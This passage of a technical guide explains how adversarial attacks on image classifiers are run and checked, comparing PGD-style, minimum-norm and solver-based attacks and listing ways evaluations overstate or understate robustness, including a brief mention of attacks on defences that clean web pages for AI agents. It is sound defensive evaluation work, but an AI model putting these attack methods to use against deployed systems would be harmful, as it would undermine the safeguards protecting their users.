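In the earlier example of a pixel value with a limit of 8 and a peak at 7, such an attack with γ = 0.25 and a start at 0 takes the change to 2, 3.5, 4.6, 5.5, 6.1, 6.6, 6.9 and then 7.2. The gradient now points inwards, so the next step covers a quarter of the distance to −8 and takes the change back to 3.4. Outward steps get shorter near the limit while inward steps stay long, so the attack has to reduce γ as it goes to settle near 7.

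A value at 7.9 with an outward gradient moves by only 0.025, almost as little as under clipping. So some of the movement that PGD appears to lose to clipping is lost because of the limit itself, and any attack that stays within the limit at every step loses it too.

### Letting the limit move

Minimum-norm attacks search for the nearest adversarial example to each image, so they have no fixed ε to enforce.

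The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which is also part of AutoAttack, belongs to a family that Liang and colleagues call iterative linearisation. Each step replaces the network's decision boundary with a flat approximation and projects onto the part of it inside the box. Suppose the true class leads a rival by 0.115 in the two-pixel picture, and the rival's score relative to the true class has the gradient (2.0, −0.3). Under l∞, the nearest point on the flat boundary is 0.115 / (2.0 + 0.3) = 0.05 away, so the first pixel rises by 0.05 and the second falls by 0.05. Under l2, the distance is 0.115 / √(2.0² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.057. The real boundary curves, so FAB repeats the calculation from the new point. It also pulls the search back towards the original image.

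Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), an l2 attack, uses a simpler rule. It takes a gradient step of fixed length, then rescales the total change to the picture so that its length equals the current radius. If the resulting picture is adversarial, the radius shrinks by 5%, and otherwise it grows by 5%. A radius that starts at 1 falls to 0.40 after 18 successes in a row. If the nearest adversarial example is about that far away, the radius then stays near 0.40 while the direction improves. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends this idea to other norms. Until it first succeeds, FMN sets its radius from an estimate of the distance to the boundary, which it computes in much the same way as FAB.

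DDN and FMN still project onto a ball and clip to the box at every step, but they don't keep the ball's radius fixed. Early in the search, the ball can be much larger than the final change to the input, similar to how l1-APGD searches larger balls first.

### A general-purpose solver

PyGRANSO is a solver for constrained optimisation problems whose functions may have kinks. At each step it builds a simplified model of the objective and the constraints and solves that model for a direction. It then sets the step length with a line search, which tries several lengths. If a direction doesn't make enough progress towards satisfying the constraints, the solver gives the objective less weight, as CGD does when it halves w.

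A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values with two limits each. That is far too many limits to handle as separate constraints, so Liang and colleagues "fold" them into one by requiring the Euclidean length of the list of violations to be zero. They also cap the loss at a level that guarantees the attack has succeeded, which is ln 10 for cross-entropy with ten classes. Without the cap, the solver kept raising the loss without bringing the image within the limit. The attack runs briefly from each of ten random points, then continues only the most promising run for up to 400 steps.

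PyGRANSO's main attraction is its stopping rule. PGD stops after a set number of steps, whereas PyGRANSO stops when the picture violates the limits by less than a set tolerance and no small valid change would noticeably raise the loss. If a run ends without meeting these conditions, the evaluator knows the search was incomplete. Meeting them shows only that the attack has reached a stationary point, usually a local peak, and a higher peak may exist.

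The table gives robust accuracy after combining each method's results for cross-entropy and the margin loss. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and limit | Auto-PGD | PyGRANSO | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 80.92% | 80.87% | 80.77% |
| ImageNet-100, l2, 4.7 | 40.86% | 40.60% | 40.46% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞, 0.03 | 67.33% | 68.17% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, l∞, 0.016 | 45.20% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

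PyGRANSO was slightly stronger than Auto-PGD under l2, where Auto-PGD's projection is not exact, and weaker under l∞, where the projection is exact. The results depend heavily on the loss. With cross-entropy alone under l∞, PyGRANSO reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 88.71%, barely below its clean accuracy of 90.81%, while Auto-PGD reduced it to 69.44%.

The solver was about ten times slower than Auto-PGD at a fixed limit. For minimum-norm problems, it was faster than FAB except under l∞ on CIFAR-10. Its default tolerance in these tests was 0.01, which would let a single pixel value exceed an l∞ limit of 0.03 by a third, so an evaluator should clip the final image and test it again before counting a success.

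### How the attacks rank on AttackBench

AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, is the broadest comparison between clipping attacks and minimum-norm attacks. It allows each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. Attacks score higher for smaller changes to the image, so those with a fixed limit, such as PGD, must search for the smallest ε that works. They run at one ε, double it after a failure or halve it after a success, and then narrow the range, for ten runs in all. Each run therefore has about 200 passes, enough for 100 steps.

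The table shows selected CIFAR-10 scores, averaged over five networks. PDPGD, another minimum-norm attack, adjusts the relative weight of distance and misclassification during the run, whereas Carlini and Wagner searched for this weight, c, by repeating the whole attack.

| Norm | Attack | Projects onto a fixed ball? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | Auto-PGD, targeted | yes | 97.6% |
| l∞ | Auto-PGD | yes | 97.5% |
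| l∞ | Basic iterative method | yes | 94.6% |
| l∞ | PDPGD | no | 90.8% |
| l2 | DDN | no | 92.9% |
| l2 | Auto-PGD | yes | 92.9% |
| l2 | FMN | no | 90.8% |
| l1 | PDPGD | no | 93.2% |
| l1 | l1-APGD | yes | 90.9% |

Under l∞, the four best attacks on CIFAR-10 all clip after each step, even though they had to divide their budget among ten values of ε. This is strong evidence that clipping does not seriously weaken attacks in that setting. Under l2 and l1, where many attacks project less accurately, minimum-norm attacks tied for first or won. The leading attacks were closer together on ImageNet, where the top five under l∞ scored from 97.0% to 99.2%.

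Carlini and Wagner's l∞ attack, which uses a shrinking threshold, was among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10, scoring 62.5%. It was designed for far longer runs, so its low score is due to the limited budget as well as the penalty. Their l2 attack did much better with the same budget, scoring 94.4% on a recent adversarially trained network.

FAB's results varied far more with the network. Under l∞ it scored 98.4% and 96.6% on two CIFAR-10 networks. On a third, which uses k-winners-take-all, a defence that masks gradients, its two main implementations scored below 1%, while Auto-PGD scored 93% to 96%. FAB found an adversarial example for nearly every image on that network, but much farther from the image than necessary. DeepFool, an older attack that also treats the boundary as flat, failed in the same way. A jagged loss probably makes the estimated distance to the boundary meaningless,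 which hurts these attacks more than those that use only the direction of the gradient.

The choice of implementation often mattered more than how the attack handled the limit. On one l2 network, FMN scored 96.4% in its original version and 48.0% in the Foolbox library. On ImageNet under l∞, Auto-PGD scored 97.0% in one library and 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues note that the library used the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy. Measured speed also depended on the implementation. On one CIFAR-10 network, DDN took 278 seconds and the original Auto-PGD took 709, but a faster implementation of Auto-PGD took 277 and scored almost the same.

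AttackBench's 20 attacks do not include CGD, RGD, PyGRANSO or any Frank–Wolfe attack, so the evidence for those comes from their own designers or is missing. More recently, strong results in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* suggest that loosening the limit can help, but Liu and colleagues also report gains over earlier methods with an attack that clips after every step.

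### When the alternatives are worth their cost

For robust accuracy at a single l∞ limit, Auto-PGD with a well-chosen loss is the better first attack. CGD is worth adding when a few tenths of a percentage point could change a ranking, because different attacks succeed on different images. At 8/255, CGD found between 6 and 49 targeted adversarial examples per 10,000 attempts that none of four Auto-PGD versions found. Before adding CGD, an evaluator should check whether a few extra restarts of Auto-PGD find as many, since restarts need no tuning.

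RGD makes sense when the attack can take only a few steps. Over 100 steps, its advantage is too small to justify tuning another step size, which for raw gradients can range from 1 to more than 10,000.

DDN or FMN is a good choice for plotting robust accuracy against ε, particularly under l2. One run replaces a series of Auto-PGD runs at different limits. FAB can also be used this way on an ordinary adversarially trained network, but a high robust accuracy from FAB alone is weak evidence of robustness if the defence may be masking its gradients.

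PyGRANSO is most useful for limits that PGD cannot handle because no simple projection exists. Liang and colleagues used it with l1.5 and l8 norms and with a perceptual distance, which compares images by a network's internal features. For the standard norms, it is best used on a sample of a few hundred images to check whether Auto-PGD stopped too early.

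## How to tell whether robustness has been overstated

A failed attack does not prove that an image is safe, so an evaluator has to test the attack as well as the model. The five checks below are ordered roughly from easiest to most demanding. Any of them can show that a reported robustness figure is too high, but a figure that passes all five may still be wrong.

### Four quick checks

The first check is to give the same attack more steps and restarts. If robust accuracy drops, the earlier figure was too high. An ensemble defence by Pang and colleagues kept 48% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, but its accuracy fell to zero under the 100 steps run in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021). *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies this check to defences that clean up web pages before an AI agent reads them. Continuing the attack lowered the accuracy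 of one defence by 2.5 points and of another by 15. The test of the second used only ten pages, so the drop could be anywhere from 2.5 to 30 points. If accuracy stays the same, a different attack may still succeed. If accuracy rises with more steps, the code is probably keeping only the last iterate.

The second check is to change the attack's loss. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with two losses on several defences that other researchers had already broken. On defensive distillation, robust accuracy was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. On a defence that tries to detect and reject adversarial inputs, it was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. A large gap shows that one of the losses has failed, and the evaluator cannot know in advance which one. A small gap is weaker evidence that both losses worked, because they may fail for the same reason.

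Third, the evaluator should raise ε far beyond the limit of interest. At ε = 1 the allowed set contains every possible image, so the true robust accuracy is zero for any classifier that uses at least two labels. At ε = 0.5 an attack can turn every image into the same grey image, so the true robust accuracy is at most 10% for ten equally common classes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an ensemble defence whose designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. A better attack reduced its accuracy to 5% at ε = 0.031.

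*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in voting, found a similar failure. One small network kept 16% accuracy at ε = 255/255 under a momentum attack with cross-entropy. On another version of the network, only the single-step FGSM reduced accuracy to zero, which also suggests that the iterative attacks were following unhelpful gradients. The two web-page defences kept 30% and 35% at ε = 128/255, a perturbation large enough to turn any page grey. Chance may explain part of that if the agent had few options to choose from, but the attack may also have been too weak.

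An attack that reduces accuracy to zero at a huge ε can still fail at 8/255, where the allowed perturbations are much smaller. Testing at a huge ε can therefore reveal a bad evaluation, but passing the test is only weak evidence that the evaluation is good.

The fourth check is to run an attack that uses no gradients. Square Attack changes random square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that raise the loss. A white-box attack has more information, so it should succeed at least as often. If Square Attack succeeds more often, the gradients are probably misleading.

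In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, robust accuracy on eight CIFAR-10 networks was more than 20 points higher under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy than under AutoAttack. Square Attack brought accuracy lower than Auto-PGD did on six of the eight, so an evaluator who ran both would have noticed the problem on those six. On eight of nine MNIST networks, Square Attack brought accuracy 0.6 to 5.6 points lower than any gradient-based attack in AutoAttack.

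Another useful check is the transfer attack, which tests a network on adversarial images made for a different one. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) propose a CIFAR-10 classifier built from simulated oscillators with random starting states. Its accuracy was 76.63% under AutoAttack's version for randomised models and 81.81% under Square Attack, which is expected to be weaker because it doesn't use gradients. Increasing PGD from 50 to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 76.51% to 76.10%. But images made for an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced it to 70.59%. The headline AutoAttack figure was therefore at least six points too high, even though the model had passed two of the usual checks. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

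### Planting an adversarial example

The first four checks look for signs of failure on a model whose true robustness is unknown. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead test the attack on a modified model that they know to be vulnerable. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the whole network except its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits.
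2. Draw random points well inside the ε-ball around the image, and other random points on its boundary.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the image and the inner points and one for the boundary points. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the image.

Every boundary point is now an adversarial example within the limit, so a sound attack should find one. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also rescale the new layer so its logits have the same range as the original logits, because a change of scale could make the attack easier or harder.

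The test must not be too easy. Planting more boundary points makes it easier, while adding inner points or moving the decision boundary closer to the planted points makes it harder. The evaluator measures the difficulty by trying about as many random points as the attack uses steps. A good attack succeeds far more often than this random search. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack doesn't reach that success rate on any version, it has failed the test.

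The test flagged the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences. Stronger attacks have broken all 13. The clearest case was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had broken before. The attack in its original evaluation found the planted example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation layers keep updating during the attack, which changed the model. With those layers frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack got a perfect test score and cut the real defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

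The two missed cases show the test's limits. In one, the attack moved away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one. The planted classifier labels every unmodified image correctly, so the two labels are the same and the test cannot detect this mistake. In the other, random search alone succeeded on more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test even though they had greatly lowered robust accuracy, so even stronger attacks may exist for those four defences.

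The test assumes an ordinary linear last layer. If the defence uses a detector to reject suspicious inputs, the planted points must also get past the detector. A second version of the test instead requires the attack to find a planted point that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should fail the other.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues automated part of this work. They list six ways a gradient attack can fail and give a measurable sign for each.

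| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | the gradient is zero or the code returns an error | substitute gradient |
| Noisy gradient | the loss at 100 points within 0.001 of the image differs from the loss at the image by 10% or more on average | average the loss over random draws or nearby points |
| Discarded success | the last iterate fails but an earlier one succeeded | keep the best iterate |
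| Unfinished search | the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | more steps or a different step size |
| Wrong model attacked | the image fools a substitute model but not the real one | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Stuck search | an attack with no ε limit fails | change the loss |

The evaluator checks the first two signs on about ten images before running the full attack, because a missing or noisy gradient makes the rest pointless. The evaluator checks the next three after the attack, and the last one only if the attack still fails on some images without an explanation. For the first, second and last signs, one affected image is enough to raise a warning.

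The third failure also affects AutoAttack. If AutoAttack finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image, even when an intermediate iterate might have fooled another model. This weakens a transfer attack but does no harm in an ordinary test.

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences with known flaws, using 100 images for each. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. Applying the remedies reduced robust accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. An ordinary network and one with standard adversarial training triggered no indicators.

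The last indicator is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six more recent robust models, and with no limit on ε, the attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model. Their conclusion that all six evaluations are unreliable goes too far, because a search that gets stuck when ε is unlimited can still work well at 8/255. Auto-PGD's steps grow with ε, so the unlimited version may behave very differently. The warning is a reason to try another attack, but it doesn't show how much the reported robustness is overstated.

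A smooth loss curve does not prove that an evaluation is good. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images, using adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Their average losses rose almost identically during a 20-step PGD attack, to 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%.

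Durgule recorded the loss curves at ε = 0.1, where the two networks had almost the same robust accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%), so similar curves are expected and the contrast is less striking than it looks. The study does show that a loss curve at one limit is weak evidence of robustness at another. Durgule recommends recording the step at which each image first fails, which separated the networks more clearly. The agreement between successive gradients was a poor indicator of robustness. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at the smaller limit and only 0.198 for the other, which was far more robust at ε = 0.2.

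### Causes of gradient masking and their remedies

Most of these failures come from gradient masking, in which the model still has adversarial examples close to its inputs but its gradients do not lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three types of defence that cause gradient masking and an attack technique for each. These techniques circumvented seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defences the paper examined. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the three types shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and exploding or vanishing gradients.

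Gradients shatter when part of the defence has no useful derivative. For example, if a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the derivative is zero and gives the attack no direction to move in. Yet a value of 105 becomes 112. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) remedies this by running the real defence on the forward pass and substituting the derivative of a similar smooth function on the backward pass. Rounding leaves a value roughly unchanged, so the natural substitute is a derivative of 1. Pintor and colleagues used substitutes of this kind and a better loss to reduce the accuracy of a defence based on JPEG compression to 1%. Attacks that ignored the compression had left it at 51% to 74%.

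Some papers still report blocked gradients as robustness. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) adds a blurring step whose code blocks gradients from reaching the attacker, and credits this with a significant gain in white-box robust accuracy. An attacker who has the code can rewrite the blurring so that gradients pass through, so the reported gain is weak evidence of how many adversarial examples remain.

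*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong gradient masking in fully differentiable models with an extra convolutional front end. Checking an architecture for non-differentiable steps, such as rounding or compression, is therefore not enough to rule out masking.

Randomness causes the second type. If a defence adds random noise to the image before classifying it, each gradient is correct for one draw of the noise but may be wrong for the next. An attacker can reduce this error by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose the average gradient for one pixel value is 0.1, and single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise in the gradient is normally distributed, a single draw has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 67%, and averaging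 100 raises it to 84%. Taking many small steps has a similar effect, because the errors of successive steps partly cancel.

A smoothed gradient can also help attack deterministic networks with a very jagged loss. Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all defence sets all but the k largest activations in each layer to zero, so a tiny change in the image can switch different units on and off. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small random changes to the image at each step, and their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%, below what adversarial training achieves alone.

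If a model is randomised, the evaluator also needs to score the final images over repeated draws. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked the same 60 images three times. With a single draw per image, robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 draws per image, it was 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33%.

The third type occurs when gradients vanish or explode. Saturated probabilities can cause this, and attacking the logits instead avoids that problem. It can also happen when a defence passes the image through a network many times, because the gradient is then a product of many factors. A substitute gradient can bypass those repeated passes, but it may guide the attack poorly, as the tests of diffusion purification below show.

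### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack builds two of the checks, a second loss and a gradient-free attack, into one standard test. Its settings are the same for every model:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, in a run of 100 steps against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), with the same nine targets and 100 steps each.
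4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries to the model.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Croce and Hein chose attacks that work differently so that each could succeed on images where the others fail.

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and found a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Most drops were smaller, with a median of 3.9 points over the 46 models in the main results. The one exception had a published robust accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack. Its original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

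Auto-PGD with targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks, never more than 12 points worse than the best one. The largest gap to the best attack was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all model shows why the combination helps. They had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Before any attack, the network correctly classified 79.28% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

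| Attack | Robust accuracy | Images broken, out of 7,928 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% | 3,929 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% | 4,694 |
| FAB | 79.28% | 0 |
| Square Attack | 20.44% | 5,884 |
| All four combined | 18.50% | 6,078 |

An evaluator who used only FAB would have reported that the attack did no damage. Square Attack beat the best gradient attack by almost 12 points, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. The two versions of Auto-PGD still caused misclassifications on 194 images that Square Attack had missed.

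An evaluator who sees the same sign should distrust the combined figure. If misleading gradients weaken three of the four attacks, the result depends mainly on a random search with a limited number of queries. RobustBench now lists 7.40% for this model instead of 18.50%.

For randomised models, a separate version of AutoAttack averages 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD and uses only untargeted losses. Its Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 random draws of the model's output. Croce and Hein left FAB out of this version because its images barely cross the decision boundary and may fail on the next draw. For nine randomised models, this version found lower robust accuracy than had been published, by more than 10 percentage points for seven of them.

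### Adaptive attacks

No fixed set of attacks can suit every defence. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences. Nearly all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, often by reusing one that had broken an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 with known techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on all of them.

Their attacks were usually simpler than the originals because they targeted the part of the defence that mattered. One defence combined four loss terms to score each class, and its designers had attacked all four together. Only one term had much influence on the scores. Attacking that term while evading the defence's detector reduced accuracy to 1%.

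Another defence compared an image's logits before and after adding noise, and rejected the image if they changed unusually. Ordinary attacks produced images that were either too sensitive to noise or not sensitive enough. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the logits match those of an unmodified image from another class. This lowered accuracy to 17%, and averaging over random draws lowered it to zero. More steps of a standard attack might never have found these images, because its loss ignored the detector. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, meaning that even maximising it may not produce a successful attack.

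"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concluded that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, cannot be automated. The same problem applies to language-model defences, because resisting a fixed list of known attacks is little evidence that a defence will resist an attacker who studies it.

"Ensemble everything everywhere" is a more recent example. This defence classifies several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its combining rule, CrossMax, subtracts the highest scores and then keeps only the third-highest score for each class. The output therefore depends on a few scores at a time, and a small change in the image can alter which ones.

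*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports two signs that the defence's robustness had been overstated. The original evaluation passed the planted-example test only 60% of the time, and a plot of the loss around an image showed large spikes, which mostly disappeared with the randomness held fixed. The defence had still resisted AutoAttack, and an attack with no size limit had produced changes that resembled the target class, as happens with many robust networks.

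They then built an attack in stages. First they replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. Next they averaged gradients over random draws. Finally, they used more steps, up to 100 draws per step, and a margin-type loss.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
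| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| with CrossMax replaced | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| with averaging over draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| with the final changes | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10, and no standard attack would have done that without someone reading the defence. Combining this attack with a version of Auto-PGD that starts from a larger ε lowered the figures slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%. These results use only 100 images per dataset, so they could be off by several points, but sampling error cannot explain a gap of 50 points. They come from a corrected version of the study, because the first version allowed changes that were too large.

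Diffusion purification is harder to evaluate because computing the exact gradient is possible but takes a lot of computation. DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a generative model in dozens of steps before classifying the result. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts that DiffPure's designers ran AutoAttack with estimated gradients and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *ADBM* (2024) judged earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient and instead used exact gradients, many random draws and many steps.

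Du and colleagues tested a larger range of defences in the same way. The usual method of computing an exact gradient keeps every intermediate calculation in the graphics processor's memory, which ran out after 150 steps in their tests. They stored only the intermediate images and recalculated one step at a time while working backwards. This doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. On 510 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 42.75%. On 100 ImageNet images, it was 22% with one classifier and 34% with another, compared with published figures of 40.93% and 44.39%.

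They also compared substitute and exact gradients directly. Both attacks in this table took 100 steps and averaged 20 draws per step. The energy-based defence moves an image through 1,500 small random steps towards more typical pictures.

| Defence | Substitute gradients | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Discrete diffusion | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based purification | 49.80% | 6.08% |

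The published figure of 54.9% for the energy-based defence was based on substitute gradients. An evaluator should therefore use substitutes only for steps that have no useful derivative, and compute the exact gradient for the rest.

Because RobustBench relies on AutoAttack, it can share that test's blind spots. *RobustBench* invites outside researchers to submit adaptive evaluations, especially where AutoAttack appears to overstate robustness. According to Pintor and colleagues, the leaderboard also flags entries on which Square Attack beats the gradient attacks. A model's ranking can therefore change even when no new model is added, as MeanSparse's did, so anyone who cites a ranking should give its date.

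Papers can keep citing a robustness figure after a stronger attack has lowered it. Habibi and colleagues compared their defence's 76.63% with 71.29% for DiffPure and described the difference as a gain of 5.34 points over the best earlier randomised defence. Du and colleagues had reduced DiffPure's figure to 42.75% a few months before. Neither the 71.29% nor the 76.63% comes from an attack as thorough as the one Du and colleagues used, so the comparison does not establish which defence is more robust.

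## How an attack can understate robustness

Apart from sampling error, measured robust accuracy can be lower than the true value only if some of the counted successes are invalid. Invalid successes are easier to find than missed adversarial examples, because the evaluator has the images counted as broken and can check each one.

After an invalid success is rejected, the attack may still find a valid adversarial example for the same image. The evaluator should therefore correct the fault and rerun the attack before counting the image as robust.

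### Changes that exceed the limit

The simplest fault is a final image outside the lp ball or the box. The first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) had this fault in its attack on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence. It reported robust accuracies of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100, which were later corrected to 10.9% and 13.6%.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack that exceeded its limit of 8/255. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and each round clipped the change relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. The largest change grew to about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could reach 160/255. A check inside the PGD loop would have missed the error because each round stayed within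 8/255 of the image it started from.

Fort, who co-designed the defence, argues that it keeps meaningful robustness and reports a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100. That figure is for a stronger version of the defence, so it doesn't contradict the corrected 13.6%. The error made the defence look weaker than it was, but the main finding holds because the corrected figures are still far below AutoAttack's.

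To catch such errors, the evaluator can save every successful image and compare it with the original test image, using a script that shares no code with the attack. The script measures the change in the relevant norm and checks that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. A tolerance of about one millionth allows for 32-bit rounding. The check is essential for attacks that by design leave the allowed set during the search, such as CGD and l1-APGD.

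### Limits in the wrong units

An image classifier usually consists of a normaliser, which rescales the pixel values, and a network, as Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*. A common normaliser subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a limit of 8/255 on pixel changes becomes 32/255 after normalisation. An attack that applies the 32/255 limit to the pixels themselves allows changes four times too large, so it understates robustness. Applying the 8/255 limit to the normalised values overstates robustness, because the attack can then change the pixels by only 2/255.

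An attack can get the box constraint wrong in the same way. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, valid normalised values run from −2 to 2. If the attack clips them to the range 0 to 1, every pixel value ends up between 0.5 and 0.75. A dark pixel changes from 0.1 to 0.5, a difference of 102 brightness levels.

Treating the normaliser as part of the model avoids both problems, because the attack then works only with ordinary pixel values. These mistakes also show up in the saved images. With a limit of 8/255, PGD usually changes some pixel values by the full 8 levels. If the largest change across all the images is 2 levels, the attack probably used too small a limit, and if it is 32, the limit was too large.

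### Rounding to 8 bits

PGD produces fractional pixel values, and rounding them to fit a PNG or JPEG file can make a successful attack fail. Whether the attack should still count as a success depends on the threat model. The allowed set as defined so far includes fractional values, but an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file cannot use them.

Suppose an attack may change two pixels by up to 2 brightness levels each. If it changes them by a and b levels, a wrong class's score exceeds the true class's by a + b − 2.7. The attack stops at (1.4, 1.4), where the wrong class's score is higher by only 0.1.

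| Treatment | Change | Lead of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | (1.4, 1.4) | 0.1 |
| Round to the nearest level | (1, 1) | −0.7 |
| Round, then raise one pixel by a level | (2, 1) | 0.3 |
| Round each pixel in the direction of its gradient | (2, 2) | 1.3 |

Here, ordinary rounding makes a successful attack fail, although valid whole-number adversarial examples exist. Carlini and Wagner repair such failures by changing one pixel value at a time, as in the third row, and report only success rates measured after rounding. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient to choose whether to round up or down, as in the last row.

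Bu and colleagues tested 20 open-source attack tools and found that rounding reduced the success rate of 14. The drop was more than 50% for eight of them, and in the worst case success fell from 100% to 10%. The effect should be smaller for PGD with an l∞ limit of 8/255, because most pixel values end at their limits, which are whole levels. But Lin and colleagues saw PGD successes fail after rounding, so they test all their attacks as described earlier for CGD, counting a success only on a rounded and re-clipped copy of the image.

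They also chose limits that are multiples of 1/255, so each limit is a whole number of pixel levels. Some papers use 0.031 in place of 8/255, which equals 7.9 levels, so the largest valid whole-number change is 7 levels. For example, a pixel value that rises from 100 to 107.9 rounds to 108, which exceeds the limit, and clipping returns it to 107.9, which is not a whole number.

Rounding can also push an l2 attack over its limit. If rounding shifts each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by a random amount of up to half a level, the combined shift has an l2 length of about 0.063. An image exactly at the l2 limit of 0.5 would typically end up at about 0.504. The evaluator then has to shrink the change slightly, round again and retest.

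### Unlucky draws from a randomised model

A randomised model can misclassify even an unmodified image by chance. If it is right with probability p on each independent draw, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ, as Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. Suppose p is 0.99 and the attack checks the label 100 times, stopping at the first error. The model is right on all 100 checks only 37% of the time, so an attack that never changed a pixel would be counted as successful on 63% of such images, and restarts would raise that figure by adding more checks.

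The evaluator therefore needs a counting rule based on repeated draws. The table compares three such rules on an attacked image that the model misclassifies on 30% of draws and an unmodified image that it misclassifies on 1%.

| Rule, with 20 draws | Attacked image | Unmodified image |
|---|---|---|
| Broken if any draw is wrong | broken with probability 99.9% | broken with probability 18.2% |
| Broken if at least half the draws are wrong | broken with probability 4.8% | almost never broken |
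| Average accuracy over the draws | counts as 0.70 correct on average | counts as 0.99 correct on average |

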